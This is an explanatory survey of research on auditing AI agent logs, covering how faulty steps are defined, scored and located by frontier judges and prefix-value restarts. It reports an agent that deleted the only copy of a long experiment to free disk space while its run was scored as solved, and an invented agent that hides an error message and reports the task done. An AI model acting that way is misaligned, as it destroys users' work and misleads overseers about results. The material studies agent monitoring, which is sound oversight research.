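# Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's log: frontier models against small specialised auditors

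## What an agent log contains and what an auditor is asked to find

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, not just writing text. A person gives it an instruction, such as to fix a bug in a program. The model writes a command, the software around it (the harness) runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. The harness records them in a log, also called a trajectory. When the agent gets something wrong, a developer has to read the log to find out where.

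Labelling failures by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took about 84 hours in total to label 184 failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. Much recent research therefore tries to give the job to an auditor, meaning any system that reads a trajectory and reports faults in it. The auditor may be a frontier model, one of the strongest general-purpose language models of its date, prompted with written instructions. A general model in this role is called a judge. The auditor may also be a much smaller model trained for this one job. Which of the two finds the faulty step more reliably is still an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the auditor has to find and how researchers score it.

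### The parts of a log

Most logs follow a pattern that *ReAct* (2022) introduced. At each step the model writes a thought, which is reasoning in plain text and changes nothing outside the model. It then takes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and the environment returns an observation: the contents of the file, say, or an error message. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write the whole trajectory as

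T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction, r the reasoning or thought, a the action, o the observation and n the number of steps. Systems in which several agents work together need a little more. In the notation of *RecordRoute* (2026) each record also carries the name of the agent that acted, and several records can share one step number.

Here is an invented log of ten steps. The agent is told to use a file of orders to add up the revenue for each month of 2025 and save the totals.

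| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what is in the folder. | List the files. | orders.csv, README.txt |
| 2 | Find out what the data look like. | Open README.txt and the first row of orders.csv. | README: "Dates are day/month/year." First row: 03/04/2025, 120 euros |
| 3 | The dates put the month first, so this order is from 4 March. | Write in notes.txt: "dates are month/day/year". | File saved |
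| 4 | The script will need the pandas library. | Check that pandas is installed. | Installed |
| 5 | Write the script. | Create totals.py, which reads dates as month/day/year and adds up the amounts by month. | File saved |
| 6 | Empty cells would distort the totals. | Count the empty cells in orders.csv. | 0 |
| 7 | Try the script. | Run totals.py. | Error: 13/04/2025 does not fit month/day/year |
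| 8 | That row must contain a typing error. | Change totals.py so that it skips dates it cannot read. | File saved |
| 9 | Try again. | Run totals.py. | Finished; totals.csv written |
| 10 | The totals are there. | Report the task as done. | Run ends |

The agent forms the wrong belief at step 3, although it had opened the README at step 2, and writes that belief into the code at step 5. The mistake first becomes visible at step 7, when the script reads 13 as a month and stops. The agent then removes the error message instead of fixing its cause, so the second run finishes without an error but produces wrong totals. Most orders from the first twelve days of a month are counted in the wrong month, and all later orders are left out.

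The delay between steps 3 and 7 is typical. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotation of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, but an agent can continue for many steps after a bad decision and finish without raising an error.

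### Why the final result is not enough

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for agents, mostly check only the end state, such as whether the tests pass or the answer is right. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The outcome check scored the run as solved, even though the agent had destroyed weeks of computation.

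Harm of this kind was rare in their data. Of 2,518 runs, between 3 and 14 were counted as solved despite including an irreversible, destructive action; the range reflects disagreement between the two judge models that assessed the actions. Ordinary mistakes were far more common in solved runs. In 343 runs (14%), the agent made an identifiable mistake but still solved the task. The last step of a failed run often doesn't show what went wrong either, since more than four in five failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looks correct by itself.

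An auditor that looks for the step where the task went wrong may not catch the deleted directory either, because the deletion did not harm the task. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, 54% were on steps labelled "correct", so finding mistakes only partly overlaps with finding dangerous actions.

Research on mathematics had already shown that a language model can reach a correct answer despite a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the earliest wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on one olympiad-level set. A written solution contains only the model's own reasoning, but an agent's log also contains a lot of text from files and programs, and the mistake may lie in how the agent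 interpreted that text.

### Detecting a fault and locating it

Detection means deciding whether a run contains a fault at all. Locating means naming the step at which the fault occurred. Liu and colleagues put both into one function,

f: T → (c, l)

where c is the verdict, normal or anomalous, and l is the number of the first faulty step, left empty if the verdict is normal. For the invented log the right output is (anomalous, 3). An auditor that returns (anomalous, 7) has detected the fault but located only a symptom, a later step where the consequence of the fault became visible. The difference matters for repair. A developer who starts from step 7 may well do what the agent did and silence the message. With step 3 in hand, the harness can take the agent back to the state after step 2 and let it try again from there.

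The label 3 marks the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that an annotator following a written rubric marks as wrong. Other researchers look for the decisive step, the one that caused the run to fail, and define it in several ways. Liu and colleagues number steps from 1, but Rahman and colleagues tell their judges in the prompt to count from 0 and to answer −1 if there is no mistake. The wrong belief in the invented log would therefore be step 2 in their scheme, and a mistake in converting between the two schemes would put every correct answer off by one step.

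### Deviation, verification and attribution

Auditors also differ in what they compare a log with. Anomaly detection, in the strict sense, needs only successful runs, which are convenient because they accumulate in normal use and nobody has to label them. A program learns from these runs what normal steps look like, then scores each step of a new run by its distance from them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the numbers a language model computes internally while it writes each step. Its system returns the high-scoring steps as a set.

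But an unusual step need not be a wrong one. Step 3 of the invented log is an ordinary note in an ordinary file, while step 7 contains an error message, so a detector of this type could easily rank step 7 first. For the same reason *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses anomaly scores only to pick candidate steps and leaves the question of responsibility to judges. (Liu and colleagues use the word "anomaly" more loosely. Their auditor learns from faulty runs with labels, so it belongs with the verifiers.)

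A verifier judges each step in order, on the evidence the agent had at the time. At step 3, it would compare the month-first reading with the README from step 2 and find a conflict. It does not need to know how the run ended, so it can work on a prefix, the part of the log up to a given step, while the agent is still running. It must also be able to answer that nothing is wrong. Verification is harder when a log lacks the agent's thoughts. The OpenHands harness does not expose them, so Rahman and colleagues had to drop that field from its logs. Without the thought at step 3, only the note in the file would reveal the mistake.

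In failure attribution, the auditor is told that a run failed and must find the step responsible. It receives the complete log and, in some tests, the correct answer to the task. Zhang and colleagues defined the problem this way for systems of several agents, where the auditor must also name the agent responsible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise uses failed runs and requires the auditor to find the decisive step. Such tests contain no successful runs, so they cannot measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm on one. A good attribution score is therefore weak evidence that the same system could monitor agents whose results nobody has checked yet.

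Verification and attribution can each use either a general model or one trained specifically for auditing. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values it contains. The trained auditors of Liu and colleagues and of Rahman and colleagues each have about four billion. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of the wanted output, in this case logs paired with correct audits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own audits, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring audits more likely. Developers keep held-out data out of training and use it only for testing, because a model may have memorised the examples it was trained on.

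### Scoring an auditor

Seven ten-step logs are enough to show how the usual measures work. Log A is the one above. Suppose that in every log a planning agent takes steps 1 to 4 and a coding agent takes steps 5 to 10.

| Log | Run | Labelled first mistake | Auditor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 3 | 5 |
| B | failed | 7 | 7 |
| C | failed | 2 | 3 |
| D | failed | 8 | no fault |
| E | sound | none | 4 |
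| F | sound | none | 9 |
| G | sound | none | no fault |

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the auditor names exactly the labelled step. Here it does so only for log B, so its step accuracy is 25% (1 of 4). Within-k accuracy also accepts answers up to k steps away. The auditor is right on B and C within one step (50%), and on A as well within three (75%). The value of k needs some care in choosing, because k = 4 would accept step 7, the symptom, as a correct answer for log A.

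Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the label. The distances for A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1, so the average is one step. Log D has no distance, so the scorer must either leave it out, as here, or set a penalty for it. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the auditor names the right agent. It is 50% here because the auditor is right on B and C. It is wrong on A because step 5 belongs to the coding agent, but the planning agent made the mistake.

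The detection measures use all seven logs. The auditor flagged five runs, and three of them contained a fault, so its precision is 60%. It caught three of the four faulty runs, so its recall is 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 67%. Low precision indicates over-flagging, which means reporting faults in sound runs or steps.

When most runs are faulty, an auditor can flag too many and still get a high F1. An auditor that flagged all seven logs without reading them would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 57% and an F1 of 73%, which is higher than the F1 of the auditor in the table. In the part of Rahman and colleagues' benchmark that covers work in a computer terminal, 541 of 721 runs failed, so flagging every run would give an F1 of about 86%.

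Researchers use the name F1 inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of two accuracies, locating the exact error in faulty solutions and recognising sound solutions as sound. On the seven logs these are 25% and 33%, so their F1 would be 29%, while the ordinary F1 is 67%. Some auditors give each run a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and for them researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, and guessing yields 50%.

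An auditor can also name the right step for the wrong reason. It might name step 3 of log A, for example, but give the agent's note-keeping as the error. Liu and colleagues noticed that models often gave the correct step number without identifying the actual fault, so they count an answer only if the auditor's description of the error also resembles the reference text. Their threshold for resemblance is low, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the check removes little besides irrelevant answers.

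### What guessing scores

A random guess among n steps is right with probability 1/n, which is 10% for a log of ten steps and 1% for a log of a hundred. If guesses within three steps of the mistake also count as correct, the probability rises to 60% in log A, where steps 1 to 6 qualify, and to 7% for a mistake in the middle of a hundred steps. A random guess misses by an average of 3.1 steps in log A and about 29 steps when the mistake is at step 30 of 100. Failed runs in the collection of Rahman and colleagues have average lengths between these two cases, at 28 steps in software engineering and 35 in terminal work, and the longest has 200.

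For logs of mixed length, the chance level is the average of 1/n over the logs, where n is the number of steps in each log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) computes it this way. Short logs raise the average. For example, one log of ten steps and one of a hundred give a chance level of 5.5%, while using their average length of 55 steps would give less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues report that random choice finds the faulty step in 19.06% of their failures on logs of at most ten steps, and in 4.16% on a second set with logs of up to 130 steps. Random choice names the responsible agent in 29.10% and 12.00% of failures, respectively. A step accuracy of 15% would therefore be worse than chance on the first set and more than three times chance on the second.

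Guessing by position can also score well. Naagarajan and Streif test three rules that ignore a log's content and always name the first, middle or last step. On their own data the last-step rule is right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because most of the failures are agents giving up, and the labelling convention places the fault at the step where they give up. They therefore score an auditor by its accuracy minus that of the best rule. On logs A to D all three rules score zero, so the auditor in the table would keep its full 25%. However, four logs are very weak evidence, because random guessing would get at least one of them right about a third of the time.

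## Deciding which step counts as the faulty one

The measures in the previous section all compare an auditor's answer with a label. In the invented log, the label was step 3, where the agent misread the dates, but some researchers would label a later step. Researchers disagree about whether a mistake counts if the agent could still have recovered from it, and whether it counts if it did no harm. The same answers can therefore score well under one definition and badly under another.

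### Four definitions

In Who&When, a collection of failed runs, Zhang and colleagues count the error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, each labelled with the step where failure became inevitable. TRAVERSE, the benchmark of Rahman and colleagues, uses the first mistake under a written rubric. Liu and colleagues use the broadest definition in TrajAD, counting any irrational step.

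| Benchmark | Faulty step | Label in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest error whose correction would have saved the run | 3 |
| TraceElephant | Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | 10, or 8 if the coding agent is responsible for errors in the script |
| TRAVERSE | Earliest step that meets three conditions for an error | 3 |
| TrajAD | First irrational step, including waste and failure to stop | 3 |

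Under the Who&When definition, a step in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would make the run succeed. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps are assumed to follow correctly from the change. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts as the faulty step. In the invented log, correcting any one of steps 3, 5 and 8 would save the run. Step 5 passes because the agent could write the script with the right date format despite its wrong note. Step 3 counts as the faulty step because it is the earliest of the three.

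This definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right, so it also includes mistakes that did no harm. If the agent had mistyped a command at step 1 and immediately repeated it correctly, fixing the typo would also lead to a successful run, so step 1 would become the label. Annotators have to use their judgement to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues describe them as picking the most severe of several mistakes, but severity is not part of the formula.

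TraceElephant instead labels the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this definition gives step 10 for the invented log, because the agent could still reopen the README, correct the script and save the right totals until it reports the task as done.

Chen and colleagues add a rule that if a later part of the system is responsible for catching a mistake, the faulty step is the one where it fails to do so. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, so the faulty step is the verifier's. If the coding agent in the invented log is responsible for handling errors in the script, the faulty step is step 8, where it hides the error message.

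The TRAVERSE rubric has three conditions:

- The agent commits to something, in a thought or an action, and does not merely read.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, not in hindsight.
- It sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Step 3 clearly meets the first two conditions. The agent wrote down a date format that contradicts the README it had just opened. The third condition is harder to apply, because the agent could still have solved the task after step 3. But Rahman and colleagues accept that a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it, so the condition cannot mean that success has become impossible. Step 3 meets a looser reading of the condition, because it is the first mistake and points the work in the wrong direction.

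The judge models' prompt has a different version of this condition, in which an error must lead the task in an incorrect direction and either contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct solution. Read literally, this excludes mistakes the agent recovered from, which the annotators' rubric includes. Some of the disagreement between people and models on solved runs may come from this difference in instructions.

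TrajAD's definition also gives step 3, but it would give an earlier step than the other definitions if the agent had listed the files twice before opening the README. The second listing would be a wasted step, and it would come before the misread dates. Under this definition, an agent that kept rewriting its script after saving the right totals would also be at fault, even though it had already solved the task.

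### How people make the labels

Zhang and colleagues divided their failed runs among three experts. Each expert named the agent and the step at fault, gave a reason, and marked any label they were unsure of, which was 15% to 30% of labels depending on the expert. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and each checked another's work.

A discussion of this kind ends in agreement even when the target is unclear, so agreement before the discussion is more informative. Chen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the faulty step.

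Some of the difficulty comes from the logs in Who&When, which contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log.

For TRAVERSE, two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run. Rahman and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa,

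κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.77 on whether a run had gone wrong and 0.73 on where. If chance agreement on the step were 5%, a kappa of 0.73 would mean that the annotators named the same step in about 74% of cases. An auditor that always matched one annotator would then still miss the other's label about a quarter of the time. A third annotator settled the disagreements, and Rahman and colleagues discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

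These figures may be somewhat too high. The annotation screen for the science tasks showed suggestions from judge models next to the run, with an instruction to check every step independently. Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to choose the same step. The screen also showed the correct answer, which makes it harder to judge a step only on what the agent knew at the time. The preprint is unfinished and has placeholders for some of the analyses.

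Researchers can avoid using annotators by planting errors, called injected faults, in a successful run. They then know where the error is, but they still don't know whether it made the agent fail.

### Failures without a turning point

Each of these definitions picks out a single faulty step, but many failures may not have one. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in 588 of their failed runs, or about 43%. They call these failures diffuse because things go wrong gradually over several weak decisions. Diffuse failures made up 50% of failures in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science.

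Agents can also make a mistake and still solve the task, as they did in 343 runs. Rahman and colleagues justify their choice of target by saying that a long run typically goes wrong at a single step, but by their own count this describes only 57% of failures. In the rest, an auditor that must name a step has to choose more or less arbitrarily.

### Measuring the agent's chance of success

Whether a step made the agent fail depends on what would have happened otherwise, which an annotator reading the log can only estimate. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the computer's state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. Restarts from the same step can turn out differently because language models choose their words partly at random. The share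 that succeed is an estimate of the agent's chance of success at that point.

They call this chance the prefix value, V. If hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, then V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds when it continues from hₜ with the steps it has left. At the start, V(h₀) equals p, the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run V is zero. The drop at step t and its share of the responsibility are

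Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

ρₜ = Δₜ / p

Over a failed run, the drops add up to p, so the shares add up to 1. A negative share means the step improved the agent's chances.

Three further definitions build on V:

- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.
- The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays so low that the upper end of its confidence range never exceeds 0.15. No successes in 24 restarts is enough to establish this (the upper end is 0.10), but one success is not (0.19).
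- A failure is a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the sum of all drops, and otherwise it is erosion. Steps that improved the agent's chances do not enter the sum.

The point of no return is a practical version of TraceElephant's inevitable failure. Nobody can check every feasible continuation of a run, but restarting it a few dozen times from a given step can show that success has become unlikely.

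### A curve worked by hand

Suppose someone restarts the agent in the invented log 20 times from the beginning and 20 times from the state after each step. The numbers below are made up.

| After step | Successes out of 20 | V | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 16 | 0.80 | | |
| 1 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 4 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
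| 5 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 44% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misread dates at step 3 lower the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.55. The chance stays above zero because in many restarts the agent sees the error message, goes back to the README and corrects itself. The error message at step 7 is the first visible symptom of the fault, but V doesn't change there. Nearly every restart from step 6 runs the script and gets the same message, so the estimate at step 6 already reflects it.

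The largest drop comes at step 8, when the agent hides the error, so step 8 is the decisive step even though the first mistake is at step 3. The point of no return is step 9, where 0 successes out of 20 give a confidence range with an upper end of 0.12. The largest drop is 0.35 out of a total of 0.80, or 44%, so the failure counts as erosion.

If another agent never opened a file twice, its chance of success might fall from 0.80 to 0.05 at step 3. Step 3 would then be the decisive step, even though the ten steps in the log are the same. V depends on the agent as well as the log, so two agents can produce identical logs and have different decisive steps.

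### Where the judges' labels fell

Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that check each fix. Their main agent was the language model Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted every task eight times, always succeeding on 77 tasks and always failing on 28. The study takes its failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because an agent that always fails a task has no chance of success to lose, and one that nearly always solves it fails only by bad luck.

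To rebuild the state at a given step, the researchers reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared each result with the log. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the other 24, which printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. That left 47 failed runs, plus 60 from a weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B.

Estimating V accurately at every step would take a very large number of restarts, so the researchers began with eight restarts at every fifth step (every tenth after step 50). They then searched within the stretches where V fell, using up to 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop. They also measured V before and after every step that a judge had labelled, with at least 16 restarts on each side. A curve for the main agent took 331 restarts on average.

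Four OpenAI models served as the main judges: o3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They received the TRAVERSE prompt, which makes this a test of the first-mistake target as well as of the models. (How judges score against human labels is the subject of the next section.)

V did not drop at 64 of the 95 labelled steps (67%), and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only four. In 188 answers on the failed runs, the judges picked the decisive step only 7 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. They picked an earlier step 67 times, a later step up to and including the point of no return 45 times, and a step after that point 43 times, when the run was already almost certain to fail.

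Only 3 of 138 labels were within one step of the first visible symptom, so the judges weren't simply marking that either. In one run, for example, the agent was working on a bug in the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library matplotlib. It had just read the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the spacing must be handled elsewhere and searched for a different class, and none of 32 restarts from after that step succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

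This pattern comes partly from the rubric. Of the decisive steps, 81% were reads, such as opening or searching a file, and only 6% were edits. The TRAVERSE rubric excludes passive reading, so a judge can label a read only if it detects that the agent committed to a wrong idea in the accompanying thought. Edits are easier to recognise as decisions, and they made up 31% of the judges' labels.

A human annotator with a background in software engineering did not do much better when labelling 30 of the failed runs under the same rubric. Only 2 of the 23 labels fell on the decisive step or in the short interval that contained it, and V did not drop at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that had been measured. Labels from both the human and a GPT-6 judge were still better than random guesses. The steps within one step of the judge's label accounted for 16% of the lost chance of success on average, and those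 around the human's label for 14%, compared with 4% around a random step.

Most failures had no single turning point by this measure either. Of the 47 failures, 30 (64%) were erosion and 17 were cliffs. In the second agent's runs, 40 (67%) were erosion and 20 were cliffs. Both shares are higher than the 43% of failures that were diffuse in the data of Rahman and colleagues, but the measures differ, since a run can contain an obvious first mistake and still lose its chance of success gradually.

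### Flags on successful runs

Shen and colleagues also gave the judges ten successful runs from the main agent and ten from the second agent. The two GPT-6 models, the newest of the judges, reported a mistake in eight of the main agent's runs and all ten of the second agent's. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in four of the main agent's runs, and o3 in three.

A flag on a successful run can be correct. Rahman and colleagues' annotators found a mistake in 44% of solved software engineering runs, and Shen and colleagues did not measure V on the successful runs. But their human annotator flagged only one of the same ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, following the annotator's instructions, flagged none. Most of the GPT-6 judges' flags were therefore probably false alarms.

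### Starting over at the right moment

V is most directly useful to a controller, a program that watches a run and decides whether to let it continue. Shen and colleagues tested controllers that abandon a run and restart the task from the beginning, using whatever steps remain. They did not test returning the agent to the step before the fault as a strategy. Their restart point is the first step at which a fresh start is worth at least 0.10 more than carrying on. In the worked example, if a fresh start still has a 0.80 chance of success, the restart point is step 3, well before the decisive step.

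Starting over at the restart point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, as calculated from the curves. Starting over at the step a judge labelled lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

This comparison favours V. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a controller using V would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, while the judges' flags on the ten successful runs counted against them. On the failed runs alone, starting over at the GPT-6 judges' labels gave an expected success of 0.32, slightly more than the 0.29 for the restart point, partly because only 30 of the 47 runs had a restart point. The GPT-6 judges did worse overall because of their false alarms. The labels from GPT-5.5 and o3 also came late, after about 40 steps on average, which left little time for a second attempt.

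The researchers then actually ran 240 fresh starts, eight for each of the 30 runs with a restart point. The fresh starts succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for carrying on. But in 13 of the 30 runs the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Starting over and carrying on are the same thing there, so the apparent advantage in those runs came from chance differences between two estimates of the same pass rate. In those 13 runs, fresh starts succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for carrying on. In the other 17, they succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25%. Starting over at a well-chosen point therefore seems to help, at least in runs known to fail. The live test did not include the judges' labels.

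A controller could not practically find that moment this way, because it would need hundreds of restarts to decide on a single restart. The curves are more useful as a standard for testing methods that need less computation.

### How reliable the curves are

The finding about the decisive step, 7 of 188, is weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the curves they had measured, and it recovered the exact decisive step in 28% of repeats and came within three steps in 47%. It did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosion (22%), where several small drops could each be measured as the largest. Even a perfect judge would therefore often disagree with the step the procedure picks.

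The finding that V did not drop at most labelled steps is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on knowing the decisive step. But 16 restarts on each side give only a rough estimate. If V really fell from 0.4 to 0.3 at some step, the measurement would show no drop about a third of the time, so some of the 64 steps without a measured drop probably had a small one. Large drops are much harder to miss, so probably few of the labels marked a step where the agent lost most of its chances.

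The 100-step limit also affects the results, because a restart from step 80 has only 20 steps left. Of all restarts, 31% ran out of steps. V can therefore drop late in a run because few steps remain, even if the agent did nothing wrong. When the researchers gave restarts the full 100 steps in ten of the runs, the decisive step moved later in four of them and never earlier. The problem was worse for the second agent, which ran out of steps in 58% of its restarts.

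Both agents use Qwen models in the same harness on the same kind of task, and all four main judges come from one company. Claude Opus 5.5 and the human annotator gave broadly similar results, but each labelled only 30 failed runs. The pattern has not yet been tested on stronger agents or on work other than fixing bugs.

### A step can be wrong without being costly

Shen and colleagues conclude that researchers should score auditors by how much of the lost chance of success they locate, not by how often they agree with a label. Someone who favours labelling the first mistake can reply that the rubric is meant to identify decisions that were wrong on the evidence, not to measure how much they lowered the chance of success. On this view, a wrong decision is still a mistake even if the agent would probably have corrected it later.

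The reply is persuasive because V can itself miss errors. It compares each step with what the same agent would do on average, so it doesn't detect a mistake the agent always makes. If an agent misreads the dates in every attempt and always fails as a result, V is zero from the start and never drops, even though the log contains a plain error at step 3. The 28 tasks on which the main agent always failed may well include errors of this kind, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about. V can also drop without an identifiable error, for instance when a reasonable search happens to lead this particular agent towards a wrong idea.

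The right target therefore depends on how the audit will be used. A developer who wants to correct an agent's habits needs to know where its reasoning went wrong, so the first mistake is the more useful target. A controller that decides whether to abandon a run needs V, or an estimate of it that takes little compute. Most of the benchmarks for auditors use labels that people made by reading logs, so step accuracy on them measures agreement with a careful reader, not how often an auditor finds the step that caused the agent to fail.

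## How well frontier models locate the faulty step

In 2025, general models prompted to find the faulty step did little better than random guessing. By 2026, the best general models found it in about half of short logs but still missed it in most long ones.

### The first results, in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested judges on Who&When, their collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, one per task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

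The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the logs in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it marks as a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left.

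Reading the log all at once was the best method for identifying the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the faulty step only 8.7% of the time. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, at 14.2%, but its accuracy for the agent was 32.1%. These figures are averages over short and long logs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds the step 11.6% of the time, so reading step by step beat it by only 2.6 percentage points and reading all at once did worse.

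GPT-4o did much better on short logs when it knew the correct answer. Checking the log step by step, it found the faulty step in 25.5% of short logs with the answer and 15.3% without it, compared with 19.1% for guessing. On long logs it scored 7% to 9%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Of two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 did somewhat better than GPT-4o on long logs (13.8%), but DeepSeek R1 did not (6.9%). On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), GPT-4o's accuracy fell to nearly zero with all three methods.

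A second benchmark from 2025, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues), set a harder task. Annotators marked every error in 148 logs, 841 in total, or between five and six per log. A judge has to find all of them and assign each to one of about 20 types. The joint score gives credit for an error only if the judge names both the right place and the right type. In the invented log, for example, a judge that pointed to step 3 but called the error an invented fact would get no credit if the error was labelled as misreading a tool's output.

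Of the eight models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint score for location and error type, with 18.3% on logs of agents answering research questions and 5.0% on logs of agents fixing bugs. Deshpande and colleagues summarise this as 11% overall. The model's scores for location alone were much higher, at 54.6% and 23.8%, so much of the difficulty lay in naming the error type.

The joint score also covers many errors that have little to do with why a run failed. Formatting errors and departures from instructions make up 42% of all the errors. A joint score of 11% therefore doesn't mean the model would find the cause of a failure in only 11% of runs.

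Length was also a problem with the bug-fixing logs, which average about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text). Three of the eight models could not take in these logs at all.

### Scores in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 give a broader picture. For TRAVERSE, Rahman and colleagues asked six models to identify the first mistake in a run or answer that there was none. Four were commercial models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anyone can download the other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B. None of the six found the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs in software engineering or terminal work.

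*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The step labelled as faulty is the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired, and half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after it. The paper tests five existing methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best method, which takes a vote among several analyses of the log, found the faulty step in 13.2% of runs. When given the whole log at once, the model found it in 7.6%.

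The same five methods with the same model scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When, so the model is not the only reason for the low scores on LongRCA Bench, although the two benchmarks differ in task as well as length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested several other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, on a fixed sample of 200 runs.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested newer models on Who&When: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

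| Logs | Steps per run | Failed runs | Judges | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | at most 10 | 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long | up to 130 | 28 | the same five | 25–39% |
| TRAVERSE, science | median 9.5 | 38 | six judges | 37–63% |
| TRAVERSE, terminal work | median 24 | 541 | the same six | 23–32% |
| TRAVERSE, software engineering | median 23 | 306 | the same six | 7–27% |
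| LongRCA Bench, sample | mostly over 100 | 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, whole log at once | 7.5–17% |
| LongRCA Bench, full | median 145 | 1,140 | DeepSeek V4 Flash with five methods | 3–13% |

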